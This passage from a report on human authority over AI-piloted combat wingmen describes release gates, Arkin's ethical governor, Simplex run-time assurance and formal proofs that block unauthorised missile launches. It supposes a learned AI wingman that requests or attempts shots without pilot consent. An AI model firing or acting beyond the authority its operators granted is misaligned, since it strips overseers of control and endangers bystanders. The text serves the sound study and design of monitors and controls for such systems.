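But lawmakers would have to choose the function's weights, which most of them would probably rather not do. If they decided that one unauthorised shot was as bad as losing three wingmen, software that followed the function would fire without permission whenever it estimated that the shot would save four. They might also want to keep the function secret, because an enemy who knew the weights could predict what the wingman would do.

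The evaluation function would express the lawmakers' judgment, made perhaps years before the flight, and the pilot's refusal would be only one term in the score. A large enough weight could make that refusal final only if the rest of the score were capped and the software could not ignore a refusal undetected. Lawmakers who wanted the pilot to make the final decision would do better to require obedience to a refusal as a constraint, separate from the score.

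## Enforcing human authority outside the learned software

Engineers can enforce a pilot's refusal through a separate mechanism instead of including it in the score. The learned software can propose any attack, but a missile leaves the aircraft only if a small program with fixed rules, called a release gate, allows it. The gate has to control the only path between the software and the weapon, or the software could fire without it.

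If the software had learned in training to fire without permission, the gate would block its request and the missile would stay on the aircraft.

### From request to launch

In a crewed fighter, the pilot normally has to turn on a master arm switch and press a trigger before a missile will launch. On an uncrewed wingman, radio messages have to replace these actions.

Suppose a pilot approves an attack on one distant aircraft, which the display labels track 17. The pilot's console sends the wingman a consent message that names the track, the type of target and the area, permits one missile, and expires after 60 seconds. The message includes a cryptographic code that only an authorised console can produce, so the gate ignores messages forged by an enemy.

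When the wingman is in position, its mission software sends the gate a request to release one missile at track 17. The gate then runs five checks.

| Check | The gate allows the shot only if | Best source for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | An authorised person approved the attack and has not cancelled it | A coded message from the pilot's console |
| Target | The request names the track that the pilot approved | The consent message, compared with the request |
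| Target class | The track still belongs to a permitted class | Something other than the software that proposed the attack |
| Area | The wingman and the target are inside the approved area | The aircraft's own navigation system and sensors |
| Time | The consent has not expired | A clock that the mission software cannot reset |

If any answer is no, or is missing, the gate blocks the shot. Engineers can build this default into the wiring, so that the launcher has no power until the gate supplies it. The launcher then stays unpowered if a message is lost, a computer freezes or the pilot refuses.

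The gate has to repeat its checks immediately before launch. If a missile takes two seconds to prepare and the pilot cancels after one, a gate that checked only the original request would still allow the launch.

If the data link fails, a cancellation can't reach the wingman, and the consent stays valid until it expires. Designers could require the console to renew the consent every ten seconds. Jamming would then close the gate within ten seconds rather than up to a minute. Like any rule to hold fire when the link is lost, this would give the enemy a reason to jam.

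The gate also records every request, the result of each check, the consent message and the software version. The record should include blocked requests, because a wingman that sent forty requests to fire without permission has a serious fault even if it never fired. According to Aerospace America, McMullen wants testers to be able to question AI agents after a mission, much as instructors question pilots. The gate's record can show what the software proposed and who agreed, but not why the software proposed a target.

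### The ethical governor

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues designed an early version of this idea with US Army funding. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept steam engines from running too fast. It sits between an armed robot's control software and its weapons. According to Communications of the ACM, it checks whether people have obligated the robot to engage a target and whether any active prohibition prevents it from doing so.

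If F₁, F₂ and so on are the situations in which an attack is forbidden, and O₁, O₂ and so on are those in which the orders require one, the robot may fire only if

(not F₁ and not F₂ and …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …).

An attack has to comply with every prohibition and fulfil at least one obligation. One prohibition in the prototype applied when the robot had identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the law of war stayed in a permanent store, and changing them required two people's permission. Rules of engagement went into a temporary store for each mission.

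If nobody loads any obligations, the second half of the formula is false and the robot can't fire. But forgetting a prohibition makes the first half easier to satisfy, so the robot can fire when it shouldn't. The same can happen if the robot has mislabelled its target.

Arkin's team partly dealt with this by requiring the robot's confidence in its identification to exceed a threshold that people set before the mission. But much of the design depends on their stated assumption that machines would eventually be able to identify targets accurately in war. They built the prototype in simulation software, so it provides little evidence about real sensors.

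The governor also weighed expected harm to civilians against the importance of the target. It searched the available weapons and firing positions for the least harmful combination, and blocked the attack if even that was too harmful. This is the least convincing part of the design, because someone has to assign numbers to the value of a target and the deaths of civilians. A release gate for a wingman can leave that judgement to people.

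Arkin's design required an operator to accept responsibility explicitly before the mission, but not to approve each shot. During the mission, the operator could override the governor, including with a control to stop the robot. This resembles Wood's idea of control through prior limits. An air force that wanted approval for each attack could use the same formula and make the pilot's consent the only obligation on the list.

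### Run-time assurance

Engineers have more experience with mechanisms that stop software from crashing an aircraft. Run-time assurance means checking a system while it operates and stepping in before it does something unsafe. A common version is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, in which a simpler controller based on the older 747 runs alongside the main flight controller and keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

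The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Suppose, as an illustration, that an aircraft is descending at 200 metres per second towards a minimum altitude, and that the safe controller can slow the descent by 40 metres per second every second. The aircraft will lose

200² / (2 × 40) = 500 metres

before it levels off. If switching takes half a second, it loses another 100. The monitor must therefore act at least 600 metres above the minimum. With a safe controller that pulled up half as hard, it would have to act at 1,100 metres, and the learned software would lose more of the sky it could use.

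Engineers disagree about which parts they need to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an approach in which they focus most of the verification on the monitor, the switch and the safe controller. In another approach, they assume nothing about the safe controller. The system checks that controller's plans during operation and can always return to the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that a design of this second type is safe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). In one of their case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

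The X-62A's "safety trips" are older than the AI programs it has carried. The Air Current reports that engineers first proved them in the late 1990s and that they monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that the team did not change the trips when it began flying "completely unproven robots", and that every test still counted as low risk.

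This let the team change the learned software quickly, sometimes within a day, according to Breaking Defense. Such changes were needed because early flights differed in some ways from the simulations, as DARPA (2023) acknowledged. But those flights used simulated weapons, so the trips protected the aircraft and its crew, not anyone the software might have shot at. After a similar trip, a Fury would have to recover by itself.

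A flight monitor needs a second controller to keep the aircraft flying if the first one fails. A release gate is simpler in this respect, because a weapon can usually stay on the aircraft if its gate fails. The exception is self-defence, when blocking a shot may let an incoming missile kill the wingman's leader. An air force could give the wingman standing permission to shoot at missiles, but the gate would then need a reliable way to tell a missile from an aircraft, which the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked.

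### Where the Air Force's architecture puts consent

The US Air Force's standard for connecting AI pilots to aircraft is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026), a briefing by two Air Force officials, calls it a "platform agnostic messaging standard". It defines how flight and mission software exchange messages, and the Air Force has a test harness for checking whether a program follows it. The aircraft maker is responsible for integrating the separately bought mission autonomy (U.S. Air Force, *Air Dominance Architectures*, 2025).

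This boundary would be a natural place for a release gate. Mission software from any company would send its request to fire across the boundary, and a gate on the aircraft's side would allow or block it. The government could own the gate and inspect all of its code, even if the supplier owned the mission software's algorithms.

The Air Force has not said in its public briefings and announcements whether it has built a mechanism outside the learned software to enforce human authority. Liu and Noble's list of radio messages to streamline includes "auths", which could mean permission to fire, permission to control the aircraft, or proof of the sender's identity. Their diagram of software inside a weapon includes "pre-release services" but does not link these to human consent. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA)* page, the standard for such software is not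 yet available.

The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) is a broader message standard that covers commands between vehicles, sensors and software. A common format for permission messages would be useful, but it would not determine which component blocks the missile when no message arrives.

The Air Force may have put a gate in the computer that manages these aircraft's weapons and kept the details secret, which would be reasonable if those details could help an enemy block a launch. But without public evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the promise of human approval depends on a separate mechanism, on rules inside the mission software, or on operators' orders. The missile tests don't settle the question. In July 2026 the Fury fired after an operator told it to, as it would have in all three cases.

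The U.S. Air Force also said after that test that an operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". Taken literally, this would require the gate to close whenever the data link failed. An engineer could test whether it does by cutting the link after the operator consents.

Another difficulty is deciding whether weapon consent counts as safety-critical. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* explains that separating mission systems from safety-critical ones allows quick updates to mission software without affecting airworthiness. But airworthiness only covers whether the aircraft can fly safely, and an airworthy wingman could still fire at an airliner. If the Air Force treats weapon consent as a mission function, a supplier might be able to change it in the same update as the tactics. Treating it as safety-critical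 would allow weekly changes to the learned software without changing the consent gate.

### What a proof can establish

A gate's main advantage over learned software is that engineers can prove things about it. Five pass-or-fail checks have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of results, and only one should open the gate. A tester could try all of them in an afternoon. Nobody could test every possible input to a learned policy that takes in 40 numbers for every aircraft and missile.

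Trying the combinations is not enough, because the order of events matters too. A cancellation might arrive just as the gate is opening, or the pilot might approve a new target while the first request is still waiting. Engineers can use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, to cover every possible sequence in a model of the gate. The property they would want to prove is that, for every time t and target x,

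release(x, t) → valid consent(x, t).

The proof must show that the aircraft releases a missile at a target only if an authorised person's consent for that target is valid at that moment. It also has to define "valid", including what happens when a cancellation and a release coincide.

The proof also assumes that no other wire or program can fire the missile, that the clock works, and that the hardware carries out the program correctly. Engineers have to test these assumptions on the real aircraft. Even if the proof is correct, the gate would accept messages from a working console that an enemy had captured.

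*Certified Control* sets two conditions for relying on a monitor: engineers must isolate it properly, and its check must be enough to ensure safety. A good release gate can meet both if "safety" means that no missile leaves without consent, but its check isn't enough to ensure that no missile goes to the wrong target.

Suppose that 20 of a wingman's 1,000 requests concern the wrong aircraft, and that its pilot rejects 30% of those, as in the earlier example. A perfect gate would still release missiles at the other 14, each with valid consent. The gate's target check would not catch these errors, because the software attacked the same track that the pilot approved, and the mistake was in identifying which aircraft that track represented.

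The class check could help if it used separate evidence. If it caught nine in ten of the 14 remaining mistakes, an average of 1.4 would get through. All 14 would get through if it used the same label as the pilot's display. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that running more copies of a program gives limited protection because learned components can share the same faults. It recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, and extends run-time assurance from control to perception, the part of a system that interprets sensor data.

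This would make the gate more useful but harder to prove correct. A program that compares two track numbers is simple, while one that recognises an airliner from radar and infrared data might itself need machine learning. It would probably be better to keep the consent check small and let a separate identification system veto a shot but never authorise one. A fault in the identification system could then block good shots but could not open the gate without the pilot's consent.

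A proof also cannot establish that the pilot made an informed decision. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American statement to the UN talks that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little or no judgement. Engineers could make the gate reject any approval given within five seconds of the request, but a pilot can wait five seconds without thinking about the target.

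### Retesting after updates

Directive 3000.09 requires testers to recheck a weapon's critical safety features after changes to the weapon. A separate gate can make this easier because its proof does not depend on the tactics of the software that sends it requests, although tests of the pilot and wingman together still depend on those tactics.

| What the update changes | What should remain true | What testers need to check again |
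|---|---|---|
| Tactics | No launch without consent | Whether pilots can predict the wingman, and whether requests leave enough time |
| How the software labels or numbers tracks | No launch without consent for the numbered track | Whether consent stays with the right aircraft, and how many wrong targets pilots reject |
| The pilot's display | No launch without consent | Whether pilots understand what they are approving |
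| The gate or its connections | Nothing, until engineers repeat the proof | Everything that depends on the gate |

Changes in track numbering are easy to overlook. If the software dropped track 17 during a turn and gave the same number to another aircraft, the gate would find a match and release the missile. Engineers could prevent this by never reusing a number while consent for it remained valid, but the mission software would have to follow that rule as well.

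Updates to the display could also come quickly. Military Embedded Systems reports that the A-GRA standard has cut the time needed to swap a human-machine interface from four months to under five hours in the laboratory. But testing whether pilots notice mistakes on the new display takes longer than installing it.

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page describes tactical updates that would reach the whole uncrewed fleet at once. This would help if an enemy had found a weakness in the old software, but it would also spread a new fault to hundreds of aircraft before anyone noticed it. The Air Force could send each update to a few aircraft first and keep changes to the gate out of routine updates.

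Frequent updates also make the evidence from earlier tests out of date. If the software changed every two weeks and a test team wanted 3,000 stop orders for each version, the team would have to run more than 200 a day. Most of these could be automatic tests of the data link and the gate. Tests of human judgement need pilots, so the team would have to decide which changes were large enough to justify those tests.

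Lawyers face a similar problem. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026) notes that traditional weapons reviews dealt mostly with hardware and software that stayed fixed after the weapon entered service. Mako thinks run-time assurance can help reviewers by keeping a system within limits they have examined. But rapid updates make it harder to keep records current, and suppliers' proprietary algorithms restrict what the government can inspect.

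### Accepting more risk for speed

The Air Force has become more willing to accept risk for speed in at least some of its weapons work. Col. Alec Spencer runs the office that decides which weapons an aircraft can safely carry and release. He told the industry forum where Borger and McMullen spoke that he wants engineers to stop seeking a "99.9% solution" for every clearance and to accept an 80% solution when the need is urgent. He wants them to describe the remaining risk clearly, and he then accepts it for the Air Force.

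Spencer's percentages seem to describe how complete a solution has to be before he approves it, not a missile failure rate of one in five. He was not talking about autonomy software or human consent, but the remark is still relevant because the same pressure for speed affects the whole programme. Borger said that CCA is going from design to initial production in under three years, while traditional aircraft often take 15 to 20 years to reach service.

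Spencer argues that delay can lead to deaths or missed opportunities in combat. A squadron that waits a year for a perfect clearance may have to fight without the weapon. He also wants to rely more on detailed models and comparisons with similar weapons, and less on exhaustive flight tests. This seems reasonable for missile separation, because engineers understand the physics well and can check their models against live shots.

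The argument is harder to apply to human control because pilots, unlike the airflow around a missile, behave differently when they are tired or have learned to trust a display. Mako also points out that jamming makes autonomous systems difficult to validate, and an enemy will choose jamming that the testers did not try.

A missile that separates badly mainly endangers the aircraft that carried it, and a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) has no crew. But if a pilot approves a shot at an airliner, the people who die had no say in whether the testing was good enough. This difference is a strong reason to spend the extra time on identification and consent, even if the Air Force saves time elsewhere.

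Waiting for complete certainty would also carry risks. Without wingmen, pilots of crewed fighters would have to fly some of the most dangerous missions, and the old software may be worse at identifying targets than the update still being tested. An officer could reasonably approve an update before testers had tried every condition, for example by allowing its use in combat over open sea but not near airline routes. To accept the remaining risk in the way Spencer describes, that officer would need to know how many wrong targets pilots had approved with the new software, not just that the gate had never opened without their approval.
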